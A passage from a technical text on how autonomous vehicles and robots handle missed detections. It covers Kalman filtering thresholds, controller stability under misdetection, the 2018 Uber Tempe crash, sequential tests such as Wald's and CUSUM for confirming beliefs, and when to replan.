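Trackers therefore drop an object after a certain number of misses, and that number is a compromise. *Smart Surveillance* (2024) tested a Kalman tracker on video of people walking. When the tracker kept lost people for 10 frames instead of dropping them at once, it found 57% of those who overlapped with others, up from 43%, but its false positives rose from 53 to 302. Dropping an object can also be dangerous, as in a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) where a car approaches a stopped car. Its tracker drops the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If bursts of misses average 10 frames, as in the earlier burst model, about a quarter last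 14 frames or longer.

### The critical detection rate

For some systems, the estimation error grows by a constant factor a in every frame without an observation. For example, when a robot balances a weight on top of a 3 m pole, an error in the estimated tilt grows by about 20% every tenth of a second, so a is about 1.2 at 10 frames per second.

Each miss multiplies the error variance by a² and adds Q. If the detection probability is p and misses are independent, the probability that exactly j misses have occurred since the last detection is p(1 − p)ʲ, while the variance has grown roughly in proportion to a²ʲ. The expected variance is the sum of the products over all j. Each term is about (1 − p)a² times the one before, so the sum is finite only if this ratio is below 1, which means

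p > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.2, the critical detection rate is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.31. The expected squared error grows without bound below that rate, even though the filter uses every detection optimally.

A detection rate just above the threshold isn't much better. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the expected variance of the prediction is at least Q / (1 − (1 − p)a²). For a = 1.2, this bound is 1.2Q at a detection rate of 90%, 3.6Q at 50% and 156Q at 31%.

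Sinopoli and colleagues illustrate the threshold with simulated errors for a growth factor of 1.25, which has a threshold of 0.36. In the text, they give the two detection rates as 0.3 and 0.4 and report that the error falls by about three orders of magnitude between them. But the plots are labeled 0.1 and 0.15, and those rates are much more consistent with the errors of several hundred in the better case. At a rate of 0.4, errors that large would take about 25 misses in a row. If the labels are right, both rates are below the threshold, so the large improvement does not come from crossing it and does not show that the filter suddenly stops working there.

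*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) shows that the threshold also depends on how we measure the error. For the mean absolute error, it is 1 − 1/a, or 17% in the pole example. So at a detection rate of 25%, the mean absolute error is finite but the mean squared error is infinite. Very large errors become more common as the detection rate falls, and squaring gives them more weight. The robot itself does not change at either threshold.

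For a safety goal, it is more useful to know how often the error exceeds a tolerable limit. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) analyses the probability that the error covariance stays below a chosen bound. Suppose the robot can't recover the pole after 10 misses in a row. The probability that the last 10 frames were all misses is 1 in 41 at a detection rate of 31%, about 1 in 1,000 at 50%, and 1 in 10 billion at 90%.

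### When the formula is exact

With several state variables, a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing error. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the critical rate is exactly 1 − 1/a² if the sensors measure the whole state, or if only one component of the error grows, as with the pole. In other cases it may be higher. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) extended the exact result to most systems whose matrix A is diagonalisable in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. Park and Sahai (2013) solved the general case in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*.

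The exceptions are periodic. In an example that Park and Sahai analyse, the first component of the state doubles at every step, the second doubles and changes sign, and the sensor measures only their sum. The formula gives a threshold of 75%, but the true threshold is 94%. All observations from even-numbered steps measure the same combination of the two components, so the filter needs observations from both even and odd steps to separate them. Taking measurements at slightly irregular times brings the threshold back to 75%.

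All these results assume that the filter can identify which observations are missing, so they cover misses but not false alarms, which reach the filter as if they were real observations. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) applies this kind of filter to an object detector under attack. When a manipulated image produces several candidate detections, the filter uses the one closest to its prediction. This rejects false alarms far from the object, but not one that is closer to the prediction than the true detection is.

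### When misses come in bursts

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, studied the two-state burst model from the earlier calculations. Let ρ be the probability that a burst of misses ends at the next frame, so that bursts last 1/ρ frames on average. In the simplest case, the expected squared error stays finite only if

a²(1 − ρ) < 1

The overall detection rate doesn't appear in this condition. For a = 1.2, ρ has to exceed 0.31, so the average burst must be shorter than 3.3 frames, however rarely bursts occur. The classifier that misses 5% of frames in bursts averaging 10 frames has a detection rate of 95%, about three times the threshold for independent misses. But 1.44 × 0.9 is about 1.3, which is above 1, so the expected squared error grows without bound.

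For more complex systems, the frequency of bursts matters as well as their length, and the available tests can be much stricter than necessary. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an earlier test guaranteed a finite error only if the filter lost no more than 5.8% of observations in the long run. Their own simple test raised the limit to 25%, and a more thorough one allowed almost any frequency of bursts of the same average length. If a system fails such a test, the engineer should try a more precise one before replacing the classifier.

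A hard limit on burst length is easier to work with. *An Improved Stability Condition for Kalman Filtering with Bounded Markovian Packet Losses* (2015) gives a sufficient condition for stability under such a limit. If the state is a single number, the variance always stays finite, because it can grow for only a limited number of frames before a detection reduces it. The weakly-hard constraints described earlier can also express this limit.

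### A finite error can still be useless

If a pedestrian walks at a nearly constant velocity, the errors in her estimated position grow steadily, rather than multiplying by a fixed factor in every frame as they do for a balanced pole. The growth factor is 1, so the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/1² = 0, and any detection rate above zero keeps the expected squared error finite. Mo and Sinopoli's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the matrix for constant velocity is not diagonalisable, but Park and Sahai's does.

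This guarantee is almost useless at the crossing. With a detection rate of 1%, the average gap between detections is about 10 seconds. The formula for the pedestrian's position gives a standard deviation of 9.6 m after such a gap. The error is finite, but the estimate is too imprecise to show which side of the road she is on. The theorem also describes long-run behavior, and the car has only 30 frames to detect her for the first time. At a rate of 1%, it misses her in all 30 on 74% of approaches.

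Long gaps cause the same problem in practice. In *Beyond Direct Sensing* (2026), a Kalman filter tracked vehicles from sparse direct observations, and its error exceeded 100 m in 74.2% of cases. Adding noisy reports of passing vehicles, inferred from third-party cameras, reduced that share to 8.8%.

### From the estimate to the controller

A good estimate doesn't guarantee that the car stays under control. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Tao Yan and colleagues analyse perception errors and the controller together. Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another at a desired gap of 5 m. The state x consists of the gap error and the speed difference.

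Perception switches at random between a normal mode and a misdetection mode in which the gap measurement is missing. The switching follows a continuous-time Markov chain, where qᵢⱼ is the rate of jumps from mode i to mode j. Measurement noise enters through a Wiener process w, the standard model of continuous random fluctuation. With a linear controller, the state changes according to

dx = A(i)x dt + W(i) dw

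where A(i) describes the car and its controller in mode i, and W(i) how strongly noise affects them.

The system is stable in the mean-square sense if the expected value of |x|² eventually stays below some finite limit. Yan and colleagues prove that it is stable if there is a positive definite matrix P(i) for each mode such that

A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼP(j) < 0 for every mode i

The quantity xᵀP(i)x works like an energy that is zero when the gap and speed are correct. The first two terms give the change in energy from the car's motion, and the sum gives the expected change from switching modes. The inequality requires the total to be negative in every mode. It therefore allows errors to persist or grow during a misdetection, provided perception recovers soon enough on average.

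Noise keeps adding energy, so the error never settles at zero. The proof gives the bound

E[|x|²] ≤ γ₃c₁ / (γ₁γ₂)

Here c₁ is the highest rate at which noise adds energy, γ₁ measures how fast the energy falls in the slowest case, and γ₂ and γ₃ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrices P(i). A designer can search for controller gains that satisfy the inequality and keep this kind of bound small. In the published solution, the controller ignores the gap during a misdetection and matches the speed of the car ahead.

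Yan and colleagues compared their controller with a standard car-following model, a rule-based controller and a learned one. Misdetections lasted a quarter of a second on average. With misdetections about 11% of the time, all four controllers were stable when the car ahead kept a constant speed, but the car-following model and the rule-based controller became much less accurate when it sped up and slowed down. With misdetections about 43% of the time, only the new controller remained stable, and some simulations with the others ended in collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* covers bias as well as noise and misdetections. In its simulations, a controller optimised for performance reached the safe distance smoothly, while one designed only for stability was slower but also avoided collisions.

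These results are encouraging for following a car, but a mean-square bound only loosely limits the probability of rare, large errors. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the published gains and noise levels imply that the standard deviation of the gap settles at about 0.4 m in the 11% case and 0.7 m in the 43% case. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the gap is off by 5 m or more at a given moment is then at most 0.7% in the first case and 2% in the second. The true probabilities are probably far lower, but we can't prove that from the mean square alone.

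The model also makes control easier than it may be in practice. A misdetection removes the gap measurement but only adds noise to the relative speed, whereas a real detector that loses the car ahead may lose both. The controller uses different gains in the two modes, so the system has to identify when a misdetection is occurring. This is realistic for a car it is already following, but not for a pedestrian it has never detected. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume known switching rates and noise levels, although both can vary with weather, traffic and light.

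Finally, the model is linear. Yan and colleagues argue that this isn't too restrictive, because other software can cancel the nonlinear effects, or a lower-level controller can follow the trajectory that the linear model produces. But neither method removes the limits of tyres and engines. At the start of their tests, the car is 5 m too far back and 4 m/s too slow. In normal mode, the published gains then command an acceleration of

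2.61 × 5 + 1.76 × 4 ≈ 20 m/s²

which is about twice that of free fall. The proof applies to a car that can accelerate that hard.

### Bounding the error in each region

Engineers can also consider how large perception errors can be before the controller becomes unsafe, regardless of how often they occur. They express this limit as a perception contract, which restricts the perception output for each true state of the system. They can then try to prove that the controller is safe whenever the output satisfies the contract. The contract can be strict near the edge of a lane, for example, and loose in the middle.

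Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct such contracts automatically and call them safe abstractions. One of their examples is a car whose neural network estimates its distance from the centre of the lane and its heading. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into regions and, in each region, fit a linear function that predicts the network's average output from the true values. This accounts for any consistent bias.
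2. Find the largest set of outputs around that average for which the controller still meets the safety requirement.
3. Replace the network with these sets, and use a program-analysis tool to check that the controller is safe for every output they contain.
4. Run the real network and count how often its output falls inside the set.

The third step is proved, but the fourth is only measured in simulation. The share of outputs inside the sets exceeded 90% under some conditions but was much lower in parts of the state space, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to the strictness of their safety condition. Even at 90%, if outputs fall outside the sets independently of one another, 96% of 30-frame encounters contain at least one such output. The car may still be safe in those encounters, but the proof doesn't cover them.

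Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, adapt the controller to perception errors. They search a simulator for runs in which the car violates its safety requirement, use those runs to learn a simple model of the possible errors in each state, and design a controller that tolerates the modelled errors. They repeat this until the search finds no violation within a fixed number of attempts. They used the method for lane keeping and for automatic braking with a neural network. The method adapts to the errors that matter most, but finding no violation is weaker evidence of safety than a proof.

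A contract can also cover missed detections if a tracker fills the gaps. Suppose the controller at the crossing is safe as long as the pedestrian's estimated position is within 1 m of her true one. At the last detection, her position is wrong by at most 0.1 m and her speed by at most 0.3 m/s, and she never accelerates by more than 2 m/s². After t seconds of misses, the position error is at most

0.1 + 0.3t + t²

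This is 0.98 m after 8 missed frames and 1.18 m after 9. The contract therefore allows at most 8 misses in a row once the car has detected her.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman analysis (Sinopoli and colleagues) | A linear motion model and the probability of a detection | A finite expected squared estimation error | Whether the error is small enough, and what the controller does with it |
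| Stochastic control (Yan and colleagues) | A linear model of the car and controller, switching rates and noise levels | A calculated bound on the expected squared driving error | Rare large errors and physical limits on acceleration |
| Safe abstraction (Hsieh and colleagues) | The controller's code, a motion model and sample outputs from the network | Safety in the model while every output stays within its set | How often outputs leave the set on real roads |
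| Counterexample search (Ghosh and colleagues) | A simulator that includes the perception software, and an expert's simplified model of the car | No violation found in a fixed number of attempts | Violations that the search missed |

The Kalman analysis takes little effort, so it is a sensible first check for anything unstable, such as a balancing robot or a drone. For a car at a crossing, it rules out almost nothing. The contract is more useful there because it gives the perception team a requirement to test, and burst statistics can then show how often the classifier would violate it. The share of bursts that last longer than the 8 frames allowed is 0.4% if bursts average 2 frames and 43% if they average 10.

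## Deciding when a belief may change

A tracker can follow a pedestrian through frames where she isn't detected only while the software treats her as the same object. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software had repeatedly treated her as a new object. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timed record of the software's beliefs about her.

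### The Tempe crash

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand lane. The woman walked out from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
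| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a class lasted longer, the prediction followed the goal, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to continue along its lane. Away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a crossing only for an object that it had steadily classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. A steadier class would not have been enough, because if the software had classified her as a bicycle from the start, it would probably have kept predicting that she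 would ride along the left lane.

Her positions were more informative than her class. About 5.6 seconds before impact she was roughly 10 feet from the median, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which begins about 20 feet from the median by the NTSB's road measurements. She was therefore crossing the road at roughly 1.8 m/s. At that speed she would reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first recorded her partly inside it. The positions are approximate, but a tracker that had kept them could have predicted the conflict almost 4 seconds before impact.

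Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency a second after that point, then suppressed braking for one more second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

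When the second was up, the car still couldn't avoid her within its limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, assuming the brakes responded at once.

### The other causes

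The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, along with the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not name bad belief formation, but the full report faults Uber for not managing the risk that its software would misclassify pedestrians and mispredict their paths.

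Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. So the false beliefs were necessary for this crash but not sufficient, since an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented it.

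After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian may cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then simulated the crash with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the classification had improved too, the simulation doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

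### Waiting for confirmation

Uber's one-second delay addressed a real problem, since a system that acts on every report will often act on a false one. The usual solution is to confirm a report before adopting the belief, while there is still time to act on it. The simplest rule requires k detections in a row.

Let p be the probability of a detection in each frame, and E(k) the average number of frames until the first k in a row. The system must first get k − 1 in a row and then look at one more frame. If that frame fails, which has probability 1 − p, the count starts again:

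E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(k)

Solving for E(k) gives (E(k − 1) + 1) / p, and applying this repeatedly from E(0) = 0 gives

E(k) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p))

The same formula gives the time to a false belief, with the false-alarm rate as p, and the delay in recognising a real pedestrian, with the detection rate as p. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2%, the detection rate is 90%, and frames are independent. At 10 frames a second and 15 m/s:

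| Detections in a row | Average time to a false belief | Average wait for a real pedestrian | Empty approaches with a false belief | Occupied approaches with no confirmation in 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 1.1 frames (1.7 m) | 45% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 4.3 minutes | 2.3 frames (3.5 m) | 1.1% | 1 in 16 trillion |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 3.7 frames (5.6 m) | 0.02% | 1 in 41 million |
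| 4 | 177 hours | 5.2 frames (7.9 m) | 0.0004% | 1 in 87,000 |
| 5 | 8,900 hours | 6.9 frames (10.4 m) | 0.00001% | 1 in 2,700 |

Each extra detection required makes false beliefs about 50 times rarer and adds only a frame or two to the average wait. However, the car fails in the rare approaches where misses keep interrupting the count, and these become much more common as k rises, even though five in a row takes an average of only 6.9 of the 30 available frames. The limits from the earlier calculation were one failure to stop in a million occupied approaches and unnecessary braking on 1% of empty ones. Three in a row is the only rule in the table that meets both.

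A rule that requires m detections in the last n frames tolerates more misses. With "3 of 5", the average wait is 3.3 frames and a false belief forms about every 37 minutes. Compared with three in a row, the wait is shorter, but not by enough to justify the additional false beliefs for this classifier. The rule makes more sense for a weaker classifier. If the detection rate falls to 60%, three in a row takes 9.1 frames on average, while "3 of 5" takes 5.5.

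None of these figures hold if false alarms come in bursts. A poster of a person on a bus shelter, for example, can trigger a false alarm in frame after frame. If the overall false-alarm rate stays at 2% but bursts average 10 frames, as in the earlier burst model, a burst begins about every 50 seconds, and 66% of bursts last at least five frames. Requiring five detections in a row then produces a false belief about every 76 seconds instead of every 8,900 hours, and requiring three produces one about every 62 seconds. Waiting for the two extra frames helps very little because they mostly repeat the same mistake.

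Bursts of misses affect the average wait less, but they make the figures in the last column much worse. With a 90% detection rate and bursts averaging 10 frames, the classifier misses the pedestrian in all 30 frames on about one approach in 210, whatever the confirmation rule.

### Hysteresis and holding times

A system needs a rule for dropping a belief as well as for confirming it, and using the same threshold for both causes flickering. Suppose the car believes there is a pedestrian whenever the classifier's confidence is at least 0.8, and the confidence in successive frames is 0.78, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81. The belief changes three times, although the evidence has hardly changed. With hysteresis, the car adopts the belief at 0.8 but drops it only below 0.4, so the belief changes only once. Thermostats use the same method to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

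Two thresholds prevent flickering only if the noise is smaller than the gap between them. A minimum holding time works at any noise level, because the system cannot change a belief again until H frames have passed. The belief can then change at most w/H times, rounded up, in any window of w frames, which is three times when H = 10 and w = 30. If the plan changes only when the belief does, the same limit applies to the plan, so a holding time can guarantee the first half of the stability criterion even during a burst.

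The guarantee applies whether or not the belief is true. If the car has just concluded that the crossing is empty, a holding time of 10 frames makes it ignore a pedestrian for the next 15 m. Uber's delay had a similar effect, keeping the car in its existing motion for one second after it had recognised an emergency. A holding time should therefore apply to the belief that there is a danger, not to the belief that the road is clear.

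### Wald's sequential test

Counting detections treats every detection as equally good evidence, and a run of k throws away everything before the last miss. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that weighs each observation instead and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It compares two hypotheses, here "a pedestrian is at the crossing" and "nobody is there", by updating a score λ after every frame:

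λₙ = λₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)), with λ₀ = 0

Here xₙ is the report in frame n, f₁ is its probability if a pedestrian is there, and f₀ is its probability if nobody is there. The test accepts the hypothesis that a pedestrian is there when λ reaches an upper threshold and rejects it when λ falls to a lower one.

With the same classifier, a detection adds log(0.90/0.02), or 3.8 (using natural logarithms), and an empty frame adds log(0.10/0.98), or −2.3. Setting the thresholds at ±log(10⁶), or ±13.8, is enough to keep the probability of each kind of wrong decision below one in a million. Four detections in a row then cross the upper threshold, as do five detections with one or two empty frames among them. Seven empty frames in a row cross the lower threshold.

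The test takes 4.9 frames on average if a pedestrian is there and 7.3 if nobody is. A rule that counts detections over a fixed number of frames needs 15 to meet the same error limits. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever hypothesis is true.

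The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the situation doesn't change during the test. At a real crossing, someone can arrive halfway through. If the score is close to −13.8 when she arrives, it has to climb to +13.8, which takes about 9 frames instead of 5.

### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test of 1954, known as CUSUM, removes this handicap by never letting the score fall below zero:

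Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))), with W₀ = 0

The system declares a change when W reaches a threshold a. This is equivalent to starting a new one-sided Wald test at every frame and declaring a change as soon as any of them reaches a. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes how he used this connection to analyse Page's rule in 1971.

CUSUM is optimal in a different sense from Wald's test. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore considered the worst case. At the crossing, this is when the pedestrian arrives at the time, and after the series of reports, that make the average delay longest. Among all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some γ, CUSUM has the smallest average delay in that worst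 case. Lorden proved this in the limit as false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides (1986) proved it exactly in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*.

The gain over a simple count can be tiny when each report is strong evidence, because counting then loses little information. If a = 11.4, three detections in a row are just enough to reach it. The classifier with a 90% detection rate then takes 3.6 frames on average instead of 3.7, and a false belief still occurs about every 3.5 hours.

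For a classifier that detects only 60% of pedestrians, a CUSUM test is both faster and more reliable than requiring three detections in a row. A detection then counts as about four times as much evidence as a miss, so a whole-number version of the test can add 4 for each detection and subtract 1 for each miss. With a threshold of 13, this version takes 7.0 frames on average and forms a false belief every 8.3 hours. Requiring three detections in a row takes 9.1 frames and forms a false belief every 3.5 hours.

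Neither optimality result covers bursts. Tze Leung Lai extended both to dependent observations, but only approximately, for very low error rates and under further conditions, as Tartakovsky and colleagues describe. Each probability in the formula must also take account of the previous reports, and a repeated detection then adds little to the score. Suppose that false alarms and misses both come in bursts averaging 10 frames. The first detection still adds 3.8. But a false alarm follows another with probability 0.9, and a detection of a real pedestrian follows another with probability 0.99, so each further detection adds only log(0.99/0.9), or about 0.09. Reaching a score of 11.4 would take 81 more frames, and the car has only 30.

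No threshold can solve that. The car needs evidence whose errors have different causes, such as a radar echo. It could also slow down gently after the first few detections, which does little harm if they are false and gives it time to capture more frames if they are real.

Both tests also require the engineer to know f₁ and f₀. The detection rate varies with distance and light, so the score should use the rates measured for the current conditions. If the engineer assumes too high a detection rate, the score gives each miss too much weight as evidence that no pedestrian is there.

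### Quick to adopt, slow to drop

Standard CUSUM stops at its first alarm, and someone then resets it. A car needs a score that also shows when the pedestrian has left, which can take a long time if the score has no upper limit. If she stands in view for 20 seconds, the score climbs to about 640, and after she leaves it takes roughly 30 seconds to fall back to zero.

Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, keep the score between 0 and a cap h and never reset it. They run two copies, one starting at 0 and the other at h, to avoid assuming either state at the start. The copies eventually merge. The system signals "present" when the score is high enough and "absent" when it is low enough, and there can be a gap in between with no signal. If the car keeps its last belief while the score is in the gap, the result is hysteresis, with thresholds derived from error rates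 rather than guessed.

Lau and Gandy proved that, for suitable thresholds, this method has the smallest worst-case average delay for both signals among methods with the same limits on false ones. The proof assumes independent observations that vary continuously, as confidence scores do, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no reports. In their 10,000 simulations, widening the gap reduced both false and correct signals.

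The two thresholds need not be equally strict. At the crossing, failing to believe in a real pedestrian is far worse than believing in one who has left, so the car should adopt the belief quickly and drop it slowly. Take the classifier with 90% detection, adopt the belief when the score reaches 11.4, cap the score at 22.8, and drop the belief only when the score returns to 0:

- Three detections in a row are enough to adopt the belief.
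- Once the score has reached the cap, it takes ten misses in a row to drop it. A single missed frame during braking no longer releases the brakes.
- After the pedestrian leaves, the car waits a little over a second before driving on.
- A false belief based on only three detections lasts a little over 6 frames, because the score starts well below the cap.

Even the short false belief makes the car brake fully for 6 frames and lose nearly 5 m/s, which may surprise a driver behind. Lengthening the time to drop a belief makes each false adoption more harmful, so an engineer who does this should check the false-alarm figures again. Bursts of misses also weaken the rule for dropping beliefs. If they average 10 frames, 39% of them last long enough to make the car drop its belief in a pedestrian who is still there.

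Many long bursts happen because something blocks the view, and the formula handles these correctly if the car can identify them. When a van hides the whole crossing, the classifier will report nobody whether or not someone is there. The two probabilities are therefore equal, so their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score should not change. A system that subtracts 2.3 for every blocked frame is treating a blocked view as a clear view of an empty crossing. This mistake may explain why a Waymo car rolled forward in May 2026 after cross-traffic hid the police officer who had stopped it. But a belief held in this way never expires by itself, so the car needs some other way to end it, such as edging forward until it can see again.

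The cautious belief isn't always obvious. In Rakow's left-turn example, it is safe to believe wrongly that the other car is slow, because Ego then drives straight on. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. The engineer has to work out the harm from each mistake before deciding which threshold should be stricter.

### Keeping several hypotheses

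The rules so far decide between two beliefs, but the software in Tempe had several classes to choose from. It committed to one at a time and started again whenever it changed class. The alternative is to keep all the plausible classes, give each a probability, and update the probabilities with every report. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying each probability by the chance that an object of that class would produce that report, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

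Here are invented report rates for three kinds of object:

| Ground truth | Reported "vehicle" | Reported "other" | Reported "bicycle" | Reported "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Cyclist | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Vehicle | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Suppose the three are equally likely at first and the classifier reports vehicle, other, vehicle, other, bicycle. For a person pushing a bicycle, the probability of this sequence is

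0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.00144

For a cyclist it is 0.00007, and for a vehicle about 0.00008. After rescaling, the probability that the object is a person pushing a bicycle is 91%, although the classifier never reported a pedestrian. The alternation that made Uber's software start again is evidence for this, because ordinary vehicles and cyclists rarely produce it. The method works only if the list includes the right kind of object and the engineer has measured its report rates. The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent, so 91% is probably too high.

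The system should store an object's position history independently of its class. Each class hypothesis then combines the same measured motion with the goals expected of that class, such as following the lane or crossing the road. The planner can consider every predicted path whose probability exceeds some small limit, instead of only the most likely one.

Keeping the history is also risky, because a change of class sometimes means that the tracker has jumped to a different object, as may have happened with the cyclist in the KITTI recording. The car would then attach one object's speed to another. A reasonable safeguard is to keep the history if the new position is close to the Kalman filter's prediction, and otherwise to start a second track while retaining the first for a while. Every extra track and class adds computation, so practical systems have to discard the least likely combinations.

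Rakow's framework already allows for this. A belief could include several alternative realities, one with a cyclist, one with a vehicle, and one with a woman pushing a bicycle. In Tempe, if the system had kept the position history, each reality would have contained something moving towards the car's lane at about 1.8 m/s, and the car could have braked without first identifying it.

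## Deciding when to replan

A new belief doesn't always require a new plan. When a second person joins a pedestrian at the kerb, or the estimated distance to the crossing drops from 31.0 m to 30.8 m, the car's belief changes, but braking is still the right plan.

### When the old plan is still good enough

Rakow suggests a way to define commitment to a plan. Under any belief, one or more strategies promise the best result, and she treats this set as the system's current intention. Commitment could then mean that some strategies that were best under the previous belief are still best under the new one. If S(B) is the set of best strategies under belief B, the condition at step i is

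S(Bᵢ₋₁) ∩ S(Bᵢ) ≠ ∅

An engineer would specify when a system must avoid forming beliefs that change its best plan, because this can't hold all the time. Suppose a pedestrian steps up to an empty crossing just before the last moment when an approaching car can brake safely. Driving on was the best plan, but now only braking is. A permanent commitment would prevent the car from forming the belief that makes it stop.

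The condition also permits needless changes. If braking now and braking half a second later are equally good, a planner that picks one at random in every frame can alternate between them without violating the condition. To prevent this, the planner should keep its current plan as long as it is still one of the best. Planners usually score plans numerically, and exact ties are rare, so in practice the planner should switch only when another plan is better by more than a margin δ. This is hysteresis applied to plans, and the main difficulty is choosing δ.

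### What should trigger replanning

The simplest planner runs at fixed intervals. If a new plan is needed just after a run, the vehicle has to wait almost a whole interval for it. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 7.5 m in a half-second interval. A shorter interval reduces the wait but uses more computing power, and noise can alter the plan more often because it can do so on each run.

Alternatively, the planner can run only when a specific event occurs, such as the tracker confirming a new object. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered design of this kind. An unmanned aircraft's autopilot flies to the chosen destination, and the decision-making layer above it intervenes only if the destination changes, a fault occurs or something unexpected happens. The upper layer then has a limited set of discrete choices, and a model checker can examine all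 of them. But the lower layer has to detect and report unexpected events, and on a busy street, events may occur faster than the planner can handle them.

The software can also check after every update whether the current plan still works, and replan only if it doesn't. Checking one plan usually takes much less computation than searching for a new one. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, describe a version that Veloso, Pollack and Cox published in 1998, in which the system monitors the features of the world that its plan depends on, and note that the choice of features is specific to each domain. A check can easily leave something out. If it covers only safety, a car's plan to stay stopped at the crossing will always pass, and the car will never drive on, so the check must include whether the reason for stopping still exists.

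| Trigger | Computation | Comfort and predictability | Delay before replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Constant, even when nothing changes | Noise can alter the plan at every run | Up to one interval |
| Event | Low on a quiet road, high on a busy one | Good if only confirmed events count | Short for listed events, unlimited for others |
| Failed check | A quick check per frame, plus a search after each failure | Good if the check tolerates small changes | About one frame, if the check covers the problem |

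For the crossing, a sensible design would check the plan in every frame and also run the planner every few seconds, in case the check misses something. Predictability matters because pedestrians watch whether a car is slowing before they step out. A car that brakes, releases the brakes and brakes again may lead someone to step into the road just as it stops slowing down.

### A timing budget for the crossing

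A change of plan is timely if it takes effect by the last safe moment. The calculations so far have let the car spend all 3 seconds before that moment collecting frames. A real car also needs time to process the last frame, work out a plan and build up brake pressure. Here is a budget with illustrative figures:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing (capturing and classifying the last frame) | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
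| Planning | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Actuation (building up brake pressure) | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Left for confirmation | 2.4 s | 36 m |
| Total | 3.0 s | 45 m |

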